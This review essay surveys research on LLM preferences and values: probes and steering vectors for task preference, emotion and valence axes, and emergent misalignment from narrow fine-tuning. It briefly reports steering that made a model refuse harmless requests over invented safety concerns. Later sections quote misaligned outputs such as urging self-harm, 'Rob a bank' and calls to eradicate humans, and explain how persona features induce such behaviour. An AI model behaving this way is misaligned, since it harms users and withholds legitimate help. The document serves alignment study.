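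*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) ranks 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in two ways for each of 24 models. The stated ranking comes from asking the model to compare values in the abstract, and the revealed ranking comes from its choices in moral dilemmas. When models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they chose one of these in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons.

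Leaving these undecided answers out of the stated ranking raised its correlation with the revealed ranking. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also allowed undecided answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below in many models, partly because some made so few decisive choices that their rankings were unstable. Even so, a researcher could report close agreement between a model's stated and revealed preferences, or none, depending on which answers the prompt allowed.

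*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites an earlier finding that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers elicit them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain results. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

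A model may also rank outcomes consistently without this affecting how hard it works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven recent models have coherent utilities, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

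The models' own rankings of the promised outcomes had no detectable effect on how well they wrote. Language models acting as blind judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The writing models had room to improve, because a direct appeal to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time. They also didn't ignore the promised outcomes altogether, since plainly harmful ones made their writing worse.

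### A direction for preferred tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered models two tasks and let them complete the one they chose, which avoided the need for hypothetical rewards. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and requests for help with harmful acts. They fitted a utility to each task from the choices of two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They then showed each model one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from a hidden state near the end of the prompt. The probe's weights define a preference vector.

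On new tasks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers trained probes on 13 of 14 topics and tested them on the one left out, the correlations were 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. The Gemma probe therefore accounted for about 70% of the variation in utility on a topic it wasn't trained on.

A probe might predict a model's choices by recognising the kind of task, so Gilg and colleagues trained the same type of probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that summarises a text's meaning as a list of numbers. This probe did worse than the probes trained on either model, and the gap widened on new topics. In Gilg's earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the correlation on new topics was 0.35 for a smaller encoder and 0.82 for Gemma. Hidden states from Gemma's base model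 also predicted the assistant's choices, though less well. Some of the signal must therefore exist before post-training, perhaps as knowledge of what characters in a text tend to want.

Predicting choices is not enough to show that a model values anything. Gilg and colleagues distinguish evaluative representations from descriptive ones with the example of an ice cream, which a model might represent as good or as cold. They set three conditions for calling a representation evaluative:

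- Changing the representation changes what the model chooses.
- The score for the same object changes when the model's preferences change.
- The representation has the same meaning in many contexts, so that things with little else in common can all count as good.

To test the first condition, they added the preference vector to Gemma's hidden states over one task's words and subtracted it over the other's. From the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one, the model's chance of choosing the steered task rose from about 1% to 99%. Even at the strongest setting, the added vector was only 6% of the typical length of a hidden state, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. In the earlier report, steering had shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though the model was already undecided on those pairs.

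For the second condition, the researchers changed the prompt and kept the tasks the same. Prompts such as "you adore cheese", and their opposites, changed how often Gemma chose tasks about cheese, and the changes in the probe's score correlated with the changes in Gemma's choices at about 0.95. In a finer test, they altered one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved or hated a subject. The probe identified the matching task among 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons.

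The most striking change came from a prompt describing an evil persona who enjoys cruelty. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, inserted a reply that fulfilled each request, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. For the default assistant, harmful requests scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones on average. With this persona, they scored 1.15 higher. The gap in the text encoder's scores narrowed from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse. The probe's reversal occurred only in Gemma at the end of the reply, while in Qwen, and at the end of the user's message, the gap narrowed without changing sign.

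The results on new topics support the third condition, as does the probe's tendency to score true and false statements differently.

Two further results limit what one can conclude about how the models choose. In a small trial on Qwen, the vector predicted utilities better than Gemma's did, but steering with it changed choices by only about 6 percentage points. When the researchers removed the vector from Gemma's hidden states, Gemma still made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs. It could evidently choose without the vector, just as the network with two redundant components could work without either one. The steering results show that the vector can control Gemma's choices, but not that Gemma normally relies on it.

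The general part of the signal was concentrated in one direction. After the first preference vector was removed, new probes still predicted utilities on familiar topics but failed on unfamiliar ones. For truth, by contrast, Ying and colleagues found five general directions in a row. However, the next preference direction tracked the preferences of other personas almost as well as the first.

### Preference or obedience

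A simpler explanation for the evil persona's reversed scores is that the vector tracks compliance with the prompt. Under a prompt to love cruelty, choosing harmful tasks is compliant, so a measure of compliance would also reverse.

To test whether the vector increased obedience to the persona prompt, Gilg and colleagues steered the evil persona towards harmless tasks. If it did, adding the vector to either task should have pushed the model towards the harmful one. Instead, the model chose the harmless task when they added the vector to that task. Steering also worked when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier turn of the conversation.

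Very strong steering made the default assistant uncooperative in both directions. Subtracting the vector made it refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns, while adding the vector made it reject work as beneath it. If the vector measured compliance, steering in one direction should have made the model more cooperative. The researchers also trained the probe without any persona prompt, though obedience to ordinary requests could still have correlated with the assistant's preferences.

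These results are strong evidence against simple obedience as an explanation, but the vector might still mark a task as the one to do without representing it as valuable. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out. Prominence alone can't explain the results, because a prompt about hating cheese makes cheese stand out as much as one about loving it, yet the two prompts move the score in opposite directions.

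### A shared scale with different values

If each persona had its own mechanism for preferences, a probe trained on the assistant should fail on the others. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven personas and tested it on the other six. The personas were the default assistant, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, the evil character, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences.

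A probe that encoded only the assistant's preferences would predict another persona's choices no better than the assistant's own utilities do. The transferred probe beat this baseline in all 42 combinations. For example, the assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the evil persona's, while the assistant's probe reached 0.24.

Transfer was only partial. Across personas other than the assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona it was tested on, but 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. The result for the evil persona is especially fragile. In the earlier report, which used different tasks, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.16 with the utilities of an evil character of the same name. Transfer was also close to zero for a sadistic persona that the researchers created by training Qwen rather than prompting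 it.

Steering transferred much better than prediction. Across six personas, the assistant's vector moved the average chance of choosing the steered task from about 5% to 95%. Steering may have worked where prediction was mediocre because a strong push along a direction can change a choice even if that direction only partly matches the persona's own.

The assistant and the evil persona can share this scale and still have different values. Suppose explaining photosynthesis scores 2 for the assistant and −1 for the evil persona, while writing a threatening letter scores −3 for the assistant and 2 for the evil persona. The same vector then predicts both personas' choices, even though they prefer different tasks.

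A high score therefore means only that the current persona favours the task. Adding the vector made the evil persona's answers to open questions more evil, raising a judge's average rating from 3.1 to 4.9, while the assistant's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. Someone steering a model towards "good" to make it kinder would need to know which persona was active.

### Emotions and choice

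Gilg and colleagues built their vector from choices. At Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) came to preferences by studying emotions, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's hidden states over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

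These vectors differed mainly along an axis that matched valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. Positions along this axis correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, because ordinary text encoders would probably arrange emotion words similarly.

The researchers asked Claude to choose one activity from every possible pair in a set of 64, then turned the results into Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities whose words scored higher along the "blissful" vector tended to have higher Elo scores (a correlation of 0.71), while those whose words scored higher along the "hostile" vector tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

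Steering then changed the choices. Adding the "blissful" vector over the words describing an activity raised its Elo score by an average of 212, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time against another would be chosen about 77% of the time after the first shift and 15% after the second. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how closely the emotion had tracked preference before steering.

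The emotion vectors came from stories that contained none of these choices, so their effect on choice is a case of transfer. But many of the vectors overlap in how pleasant the emotion is, so the 35 emotions are not 35 independent tests. Steering may change how the model interprets an activity as well as how it values it, because the model could read a task as a different one when its hidden states are steered toward "hostile". The model's choice between two descriptions also may not predict what it does on a real task. Sofroniew and colleagues add that the vectors don't imply that the model feels anything, and that they reflect the emotion relevant to the current text rather than a lasting mood.

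### Being on the right track

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, "value" means how much reward the system can expect from its current position. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) investigated whether Qwen3-8B, a small model, tracks a similar quantity, which is how likely its current approach is to succeed.

Researchers used 300 scripted conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. At some point the assistant works out the rule, and its next paragraph contains words that satisfy it. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state before those words from the average after them. On 25 new rules, the resulting direction separated the two parts of the paragraph with an AUROC above 0.95.

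The words after the rule is satisfied always come later in the paragraph, so the direction could partly reflect position. Position is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given how the direction behaves on other tasks. On competition mathematics problems, scores along the direction were higher when the model went on to call its answer correct, and they dropped just before it wrote words like "Wait" and changed course. Working computer code scored higher than versions with errors. Steering upwards along the direction reduced backtracking and made the model explain its code less, while steering downwards did the opposite.

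Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list. Before training, that word scored highest among the options in 21% of tests, which is about chance. After training, it scored highest in 36.2%. When they told these models to use their favourite word in variable names, the models wrote fewer comments in their code, as if they were more confident about the programming.

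This axis appears to measure the model's confidence in its own course rather than how desirable an option is. Training did not raise the scores of favourite words in the user's message, and steering on an option's words there did not make the model choose that option more often. In Gemma, steering on an option's words did control choice. The two axes may therefore differ, although Gilg's vector also failed to steer a Qwen model, and no one has compared the two axes within one model.

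### A withdrawn result about human preferences

Related work tests whether a model's hidden states show which of two replies a person preferred. These are human preferences, which the model may not share. Kirin ran this test on Ouro, a small "looped transformer" that runs the same layers four times for every token. In the first version of the paper, Kirin reported accuracies of 95.2% for a small network and 84.5% for a linear probe, and argued that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, because a probe that scored each reply alone did very badly.

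In November 2026, the third version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) withdrew both figures and the evidence for stored comparisons. The corrected accuracies are 64.7% for the network and 61.5% for the probe, both still higher than the accuracy of picking the longer reply, which is about 52%.

When Kirin reran the original test with the replies swapped, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. The original test always put the preferred reply first, and the network had learned to give whichever reply came first a bonus, which averaged 1.26. Suppose that, apart from this bonus, the network wrongly scores the rejected reply 0.5 higher. With the preferred reply first, the preferred reply still scores 0.76 higher, and the test counts a success. With the order swapped, the rejected reply scores 1.76 higher. Averaging the two orders cancels the bonus and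 leaves the error of 0.5.

The linear probe's test examples came from the same pairs of replies as its training examples, which was a different fault. The second version corrected these faults but cut off the end of long conversations, the only part where the two replies differ. This made some pairs identical, so the measured accuracy was too low.

The argument about comparisons failed for a mathematical reason as well. If a probe has weights w, its score for the difference between two replies is

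w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B

where h_A and h_B are the hidden states for the replies. Scoring the difference is the same as scoring each reply separately and subtracting, so no linear probe can show that a model stores only the comparison. Kirin's nonlinear test left the matter open, because a network that read both replies together beat one that scored them separately by just 0.7 percentage points.

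Gilg's probe reads one task at a time, and the researchers tested it on separate tasks from an independent round of choices. Its accuracy therefore can't be explained by a bias towards the first option or by reused pairs.

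## Whether good and true share one direction

Gilg's preference vector scored true and false statements differently, even though it was fitted to choices between tasks. The directions for different moral foundations also overlapped. Both results would make sense if a model represented many kinds of judgment on one scale of approval, so that a kind act, a pleasant word and a correct sum all scored high.

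The hypothesis that models have a single scale of approval goes further than the finding that they represent how positive a text is. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* had already reported a direction for positivity, and removing it reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on a set of film reviews by 76%. To support a single scale, a direction found with one kind of judgment would also have to sort other kinds, and steering along it would have to change those judgments.

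### An axis fitted to opinions

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang searched for a single axis that represents both good and true. They gave the assistant version of Qwen2.5-14B 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model answered A for support or B for oppose in one version of the prompt, and gave a rating from 0 to 9 in the other.

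They took the hidden states at the last token for 134 of the statements and computed the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation). This calculation uses no labels, but the researchers used the model's answers to balance support and opposition in the sample and to decide which end of the axis meant support. They chose layer 28, where the axes from the two versions of the prompt correlated at 0.76. They named it the valence-assent axis because they argue that it encodes both valence (how good something is) and assent (whether the model accepts a claim).

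Adding the axis to the hidden states made the model more supportive of the value statements. This proves little by itself, because the researchers had limited the steering to strengths at which support rose steadily. In a fairer test, the model judged 175 news headlines as positive or negative, and steering along the axis derived from the opinions shifted these judgments too. The researchers found the same effect in all eight models they tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters, when they steered each along its own axis.

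### Similar scores from different directions

The researchers then computed two more axes in the same way. For pleasantness, they had the model label 80 words "Positive" or "Negative". For truth, they asked 100 questions about whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, which the model answered "right" or "wrong". They compared each new axis with the opinion axis by correlating the two axes' scores for the same hidden states and by correlating the numbers that make up the axes.

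| Axis compared with the opinion axis | Correlation of scores, Qwen2.5-14B | Similarity of directions, Qwen2.5-14B | Similarity of directions, all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness of words | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.33 to 0.68 |
| Truth about alphabetical order | 0.995 | 0.640 | 0.38 to 0.80 |

The two directions give almost interchangeable scores, even though their cosine similarity of 0.64 means they are about 50 degrees apart. As with the probes that Ying and colleagues compared, this can happen when the hidden states vary mostly along the component that the directions share.

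When prompts demand one of two verdicts, the hidden states at the last token are likely to form two groups, one for each verdict, and to vary less in other respects. Any two directions that run partly along the gap between the groups will then give similar scores on these prompts, though they could give quite different scores on other kinds of text.

The directions are still far more similar than random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, whose similarity would be near zero. If we treat the similarity as a cosine, the opinion axis accounts for about 41% of the squared length of the truth axis (0.64²) and 31% of that of the pleasantness axis. So the three judgments share a large component, but most of the truth axis and most of the pleasantness axis lie outside the opinion axis.

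### Approval or readiness to say yes

A direction that separates "yes" from "no" could produce the same correlations, so the common component may have nothing to do with goodness or truth. In all three tasks, one answer affirms and the other rejects: support or oppose, "Positive" or "Negative", "right" or "wrong". The hidden states also come from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

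This objection doesn't require models to say "yes" too often, because a model that leans towards "no" could still have an axis that separates "no" from "yes". In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) found a consistent negative bias when they compared two-way choices with ratings. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models lean towards "no" whether that means agreeing or disagreeing.

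Lu, Song and Wang included several controls that bear on the objection. The main task used the letters M and N instead of A and B, so the axis can't simply encode the letter A. Another task used ratings, which removes the two-letter code. The rating prompts also mention the lowest rating first, whereas the two-way prompts mention the approving answer first, so approval doesn't always come first.

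In another task, the model chose between two words, such as "correct" and "incorrect", in a prompt with no statement to agree with. The researchers alternated the order of the words and included 20 neutral pairs, such as "banana" and "apple". Steering affected choices in this task too, which is the best evidence against the objection. But a direction that makes affirmative words more likely would also favour "correct" over "incorrect", and it should not favour either fruit.

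None of these controls reverses the meaning of an affirmative answer. A always stood for support, M always stood for positive, and higher ratings always meant more approval. Huang (2026) explains why that matters in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a study that asked ten recent models about 20 moral dilemmas and independently varied whether the question was about approving or opposing an act, the order of the answers, and their labels.

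To separate a model's opinion from its habits, Huang compares two forms of a question that differ in one respect. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time when asked whether it approves of an act, and "yes" 70% of the time when asked whether it opposes the same act. It then endorses the act with probability p₊ = 0.9 in the first form and p₋ = 0.3 in the second. Huang calculates

opinion = p₊ + p₋ − 1 = 0.2
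pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋ = 0.6

so the model mildly favours the act, and most of what looked like approval came from the word "yes".

With neutral labels such as A and B, Huang could also isolate a preference for the affirmative verdict, whatever word or letter expressed it. GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning, looked almost unbiased in the ordinary comparison of approving and opposing questions (−0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1), but its preference for the affirmative verdict was 0.42 and appeared with every fully crossed set of labels. Changing the letters therefore can't rule out such a preference. Huang measured only answers, and in different models, so the result doesn't show that the valence-assent axis encodes this preference.

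A simple way to test an axis is to invert the question. Jiang and colleagues did this for their confidence axis in Qwen3-8B. After the model had worked on a mathematics problem, steering upwards made it more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether its answer would be correct, and less likely when asked whether it would be incorrect, so that axis isn't a general tendency to say yes. The equivalent test for the valence-assent axis would be to ask whether a statement is wrong, or whether the model opposes it. If steering upwards still produced more "yes" answers, the axis would encode the answer "yes" rather than approval.

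Even an axis that passed this test might encode whether the model accepts a claim, not whether what the claim describes is good. Researchers could separate the two by varying truth and goodness independently. For example, "Smallpox killed millions of people" is true and describes something terrible, while "Nobody died of malaria last year" is false and describes something wonderful. An axis for acceptance would score the first sentence higher, and an axis for goodness would score the second higher.

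### What the axis follows when the model is wrong

When a model makes mistakes, its verdicts differ from the facts. Lu, Song and Wang used the alphabet questions to test whether scores along the axis better predict the model's verdicts or the facts. The last two columns give AUROCs.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Predicting the model's answer | Predicting the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
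| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The researchers conclude that the axis mainly reflects a model's confidence in its own judgment rather than whether that judgment is correct. The results for Gemma fit this conclusion best. The results for Mistral are less clear, because its answers were no more accurate than chance, yet the axis ranked true statements above false ones fairly well. Mistral may have given nearly the same answer to every question while the strength of its verdict still varied with whether the statement was true. In the largest Qwen model, the axis separated true statements from false ones better than the model's answers did.

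Steering provides further evidence that the axis represents a verdict. Models wrote out their reasoning before answering 30 factual questions, such as whether humans landed on the moon in 1969. Steering at full strength against the correct answer made the odds of a false argument for a false answer, relative to sound reasoning, about 19 times higher. Steering towards the correct answer reduced these errors, so the effect wasn't just damage to the models' ability to reason.

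Lu, Song and Wang call this the "subordination of reasoning", meaning that the model takes a position and then constructs an argument for it. In their examples, though, steering sometimes changed the verdict without changing the argument. Without steering, Qwen2.5-14B correctly rejected the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet. With moderately strong steering, it noted that "i" comes after "h" but then argued that "ice" comes first. With stronger steering, it correctly reasoned that "house" comes first but still answered "right". On the factual questions, steering raised the odds of an argument contradicting the answer about 15-fold.

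The contradictory answers still contained the relevant fact, even though the model's verdict had changed. If the axis were the model's only record of what is true, pushing it should have changed the fact too. The axis therefore seems closer to the model's stance on a claim, which usually agrees with the facts because the model is usually right.

Some truth probes may follow the model's stance in the same way. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe for whether an answer is true. The researchers fitted it to a model's first reply in a conversation and then left it unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's later scores moved with the answer the model kept after the user replied.

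Other evidence suggests that truth and endorsement can be separate. *When role playing do models believe what they say* found a direction that separated falsehoods a historical character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. This direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction. The result concerns a character's beliefs, and scores along nearly perpendicular directions can still be related, but if a model used a single direction for everything it accepts, we would expect more overlap.

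### Moral, economic and grammatical goodness

If a model used one scale of approval, its moral judgments might affect its answers to questions unrelated to morality. Cho and colleagues tested this with two sets of 68 sentences. For the first, they wrote 17 scenarios, ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, each in four versions with increasingly bad grammar. For the second, they placed an object from one of four price levels in each scenario. The nurse at the kidney donation, for example, wears a cheap Casio watch or a Patek Philippe.

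Models rated the morality of each sentence and either its grammar or the value of the object. The researchers compared the grammar ratings with people's ratings and the value ratings with the logarithm of the retail price. The table shows the correlations for six models. A model that distinguished the kinds of value would have high correlations in the first and third columns and correlations near zero in the other two.

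| Model | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Value ratings with price | Value ratings with the model's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
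| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Of about 30 models, 11 mixed morality with grammar and 19 mixed it with economic value. The effect on economic value was often larger. Gemma 3 4B seems to have based its ratings almost entirely on the scenario rather than the object. The largest proprietary models showed neither effect. Morality mostly influenced the other ratings rather than the reverse, since bad grammar and cheap objects hardly changed moral ratings.

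Hidden states overlapped in a similar way. Cho and colleagues computed a separate direction for each kind of value as a difference of means. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, scores along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75 across the sentences. Moral and economic scores correlated positively in early layers, but at −0.80 in layer 17. A single direction for everything good would not give the same sentences high moral scores and low economic scores, so one shared axis cannot fully explain the overlap.

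Pleasantness explains only part of the effect. The researchers wrote morally neutral scenarios that ranged from pleasant (sinking into a hot bath) to unpleasant (finding a rotting rat). In the 11 models that mixed morality with grammar, pleasantness correlated with grammar ratings at 0.18 on average, compared with 0.37 for morality. Pleasantness also correlated significantly with value ratings in 8 of the 19 models that mixed morality with economic value. A rotting rat is less extreme than an attack on a crowd, which may account for some of the difference. Unusual wording doesn't explain the link between morality and grammar in Qwen2.5 7B, where the link remained after the researchers matched sentences for predictability.

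Cho and colleagues tested whether moral information caused the errors by altering the moral direction in three models while the models rated grammar or value. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between value ratings and price rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and grammar ratings also became more accurate. Ratings of properties unrelated to value, such as the size of animals, did not change.

Cho and colleagues describe this as ablation, but the main version subtracts the moral component twice. If a hidden state scores 3 along the moral direction, subtracting the component once leaves 0 and subtracting it twice leaves −3. Subtracting twice therefore reverses the moral signal, which might have cancelled moral information elsewhere in the model's hidden states. The improvement shows that the moral direction can affect these ratings, but it's weaker evidence that the models would rate accurately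 if the moral signal were absent. The researchers say they don't know why subtracting twice worked better than subtracting once.

Asking the models to reason step by step before rating removed the significant correlation between morality and grammar in all 11 models. A significant correlation between morality and economic value remained in only 4 of 19. Most of these models can therefore tell the kinds of value apart, even though they confuse them when they answer without reasoning first.

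### Overlap in human language

We should expect some overlap in any system that learns from human language. People call deeds, sentences and watches "good", and Cho and colleagues suggest that using the same word for all of them encourages shared representations. They also found overlap in base models, so it starts before post-training. Post-training still changed the amount of overlap considerably in two of the three models they compared.

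The contrast between positive and negative is also much the same in different languages. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compared directions for pleasantness in English, Polish and French and found them highly similar, especially between English and Polish. A model with such a direction has learned something about how people use words. Lu, Song and Wang add that people often put different kinds of value on a common scale when they have to choose, such as when they weigh a higher salary against a longer commute.

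A shared axis is an error only when it changes an answer to which it is irrelevant, as when a model rates a well-formed sentence as less grammatical because it describes a cruel act. The people in Cho's study did not make this mistake. For economic value, the researchers had retail prices but no human ratings. People might also value a watch less if its owner had just committed a crime, so it is less clear that the models' economic judgments depart from human ones.

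## What narrow fine-tuning shows about shared values

The evidence for overlapping values so far comes mostly from models whose parameters stayed fixed. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, allows a different test. If researchers train a model in one bad habit and it also behaves worse in areas the examples didn't cover, its behavior in all these areas may depend on a shared internal feature that the training changed.

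Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is 3g + c on coding tasks and 3g + m on medical questions, where g is a shared feature, c affects only coding, m affects only medicine, and all three start at zero. Raising the coding tendency to 10 through c alone takes a change of 10. The steepest route raises g by 3 and c by 1, a total change of only about 3.2 (√(3² + 1²)). This also raises the medical tendency to 9, although no training example mentioned medicine. The result is the same whatever g represents, so the spread of misbehavior doesn't by itself show that the shared feature is a value.

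### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered such a spread by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for eradicating humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

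The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on 8 selected questions, but only 6% on 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The Decoder reported that the original GPT-4o never gave such answers to neutral, open-ended questions. Neither did a version trained on the same requests with secure code. The effect also largely disappeared when users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes, even though the answers in that data stayed the same.

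The secure-code version shows that training on code was not enough to cause the effect. The educational version suggests that the intention behind an answer matters, since giving a student a flawed example is helpful and secretly adding the flaw to someone's software is not. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that the model could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

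Three explanations make different predictions:

- A general value feature would place all conduct on one scale from good to bad. Pushing a model down that scale should increase every kind of misconduct together. The entanglement of moral value with other kinds of value would be one reason for bad code to affect it.
- A stored persona is a character that the model learned from its training text. Strengthening it should produce that character's particular mix of misconduct, and different training data might strengthen different characters.
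- Plain similarity of prompts would carry a new habit over to questions that resemble the training examples. Misconduct should then fade as the resemblance does.

### Directions and features that control misconduct

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a feature shared by models fine-tuned on different data. They took a fine-tuned model's mean hidden state over misaligned answers and subtracted its mean over aligned answers. Steering an aligned model along the resulting direction made it misaligned, and removing the direction from models fine-tuned on other data made them more aligned. The directions computed from different fine-tuned versions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

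They later argued (2026) that the broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one because it is more efficient and more stable. By adding a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, they could still find solutions that avoided broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution without such a penalty. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules. Among versions that learned the advice equally well, none behaved substantially better elsewhere. Both results fit the example with g, but neither shows what g is.

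*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of eight subjects made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct advice did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank."

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's hidden states into 2.1 million features. It then tested the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after harmful fine-tuning by steering the model with each one. Of the ten that most strongly produced misalignment, the strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask a model to adopt an unrestricted persona. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o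 misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in versions trained on insecure code or bad advice. Its activity also separated all the aligned models in the study from all the misaligned ones.

Several personas explain these results better than a single scale of value does. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

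*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis in four open models. Steering with individual features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62% and lowered it in misaligned models almost to their original rates. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

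Nadaf tested whether a persona exists in a model before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen assistant the same answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The main differences between the resulting hidden states gave a small set of directions, which overlapped strongly across four subjects. Nadaf then either removed these directions during fine-tuning or added them to the original model.

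| Change to the model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning only | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the original model, without fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |

Removing the persona directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Removing them throughout fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0. The experiment therefore didn't separate the broad misalignment from the narrow habit of giving bad advice. The random directions were also a weak control because Nadaf did not match them to the share of the hidden states that the persona directions carry.

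The educational control failed in this model as well. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for versions trained on the educational data. Nadaf found that intention had a small effect in the first step of training but no visible effect on the answers.

### Misconduct fades with distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that similarity to the training data explains much of the spread. They took 822 questions from real chatbot conversations, all of which could receive a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each question's hidden state and the average hidden state of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100.

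Questions closer to the training data received more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average Spearman rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. A simple model of learning predicts this pattern. In this model, an answer depends on the score w · h, where w is the weights and h is a hidden state. If training adds a small multiple of one hidden state h to w, the score for another hidden state h′ changes in proportion to h · h′.

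The correlation may overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, and distance may predict it only weakly. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance and averaged the ratings in groups of up to 20, and the description of the method suggests that the published correlation comes from these averages. Suppose distance explains 5% of the variation between individual questions, a correlation of about −0.22. Averaging 20 questions at nearly the same distance preserves that 5% but shrinks the other 95% to 4.75% of the original variation. Distance then explains about half of what remains, and the correlation becomes −0.72.

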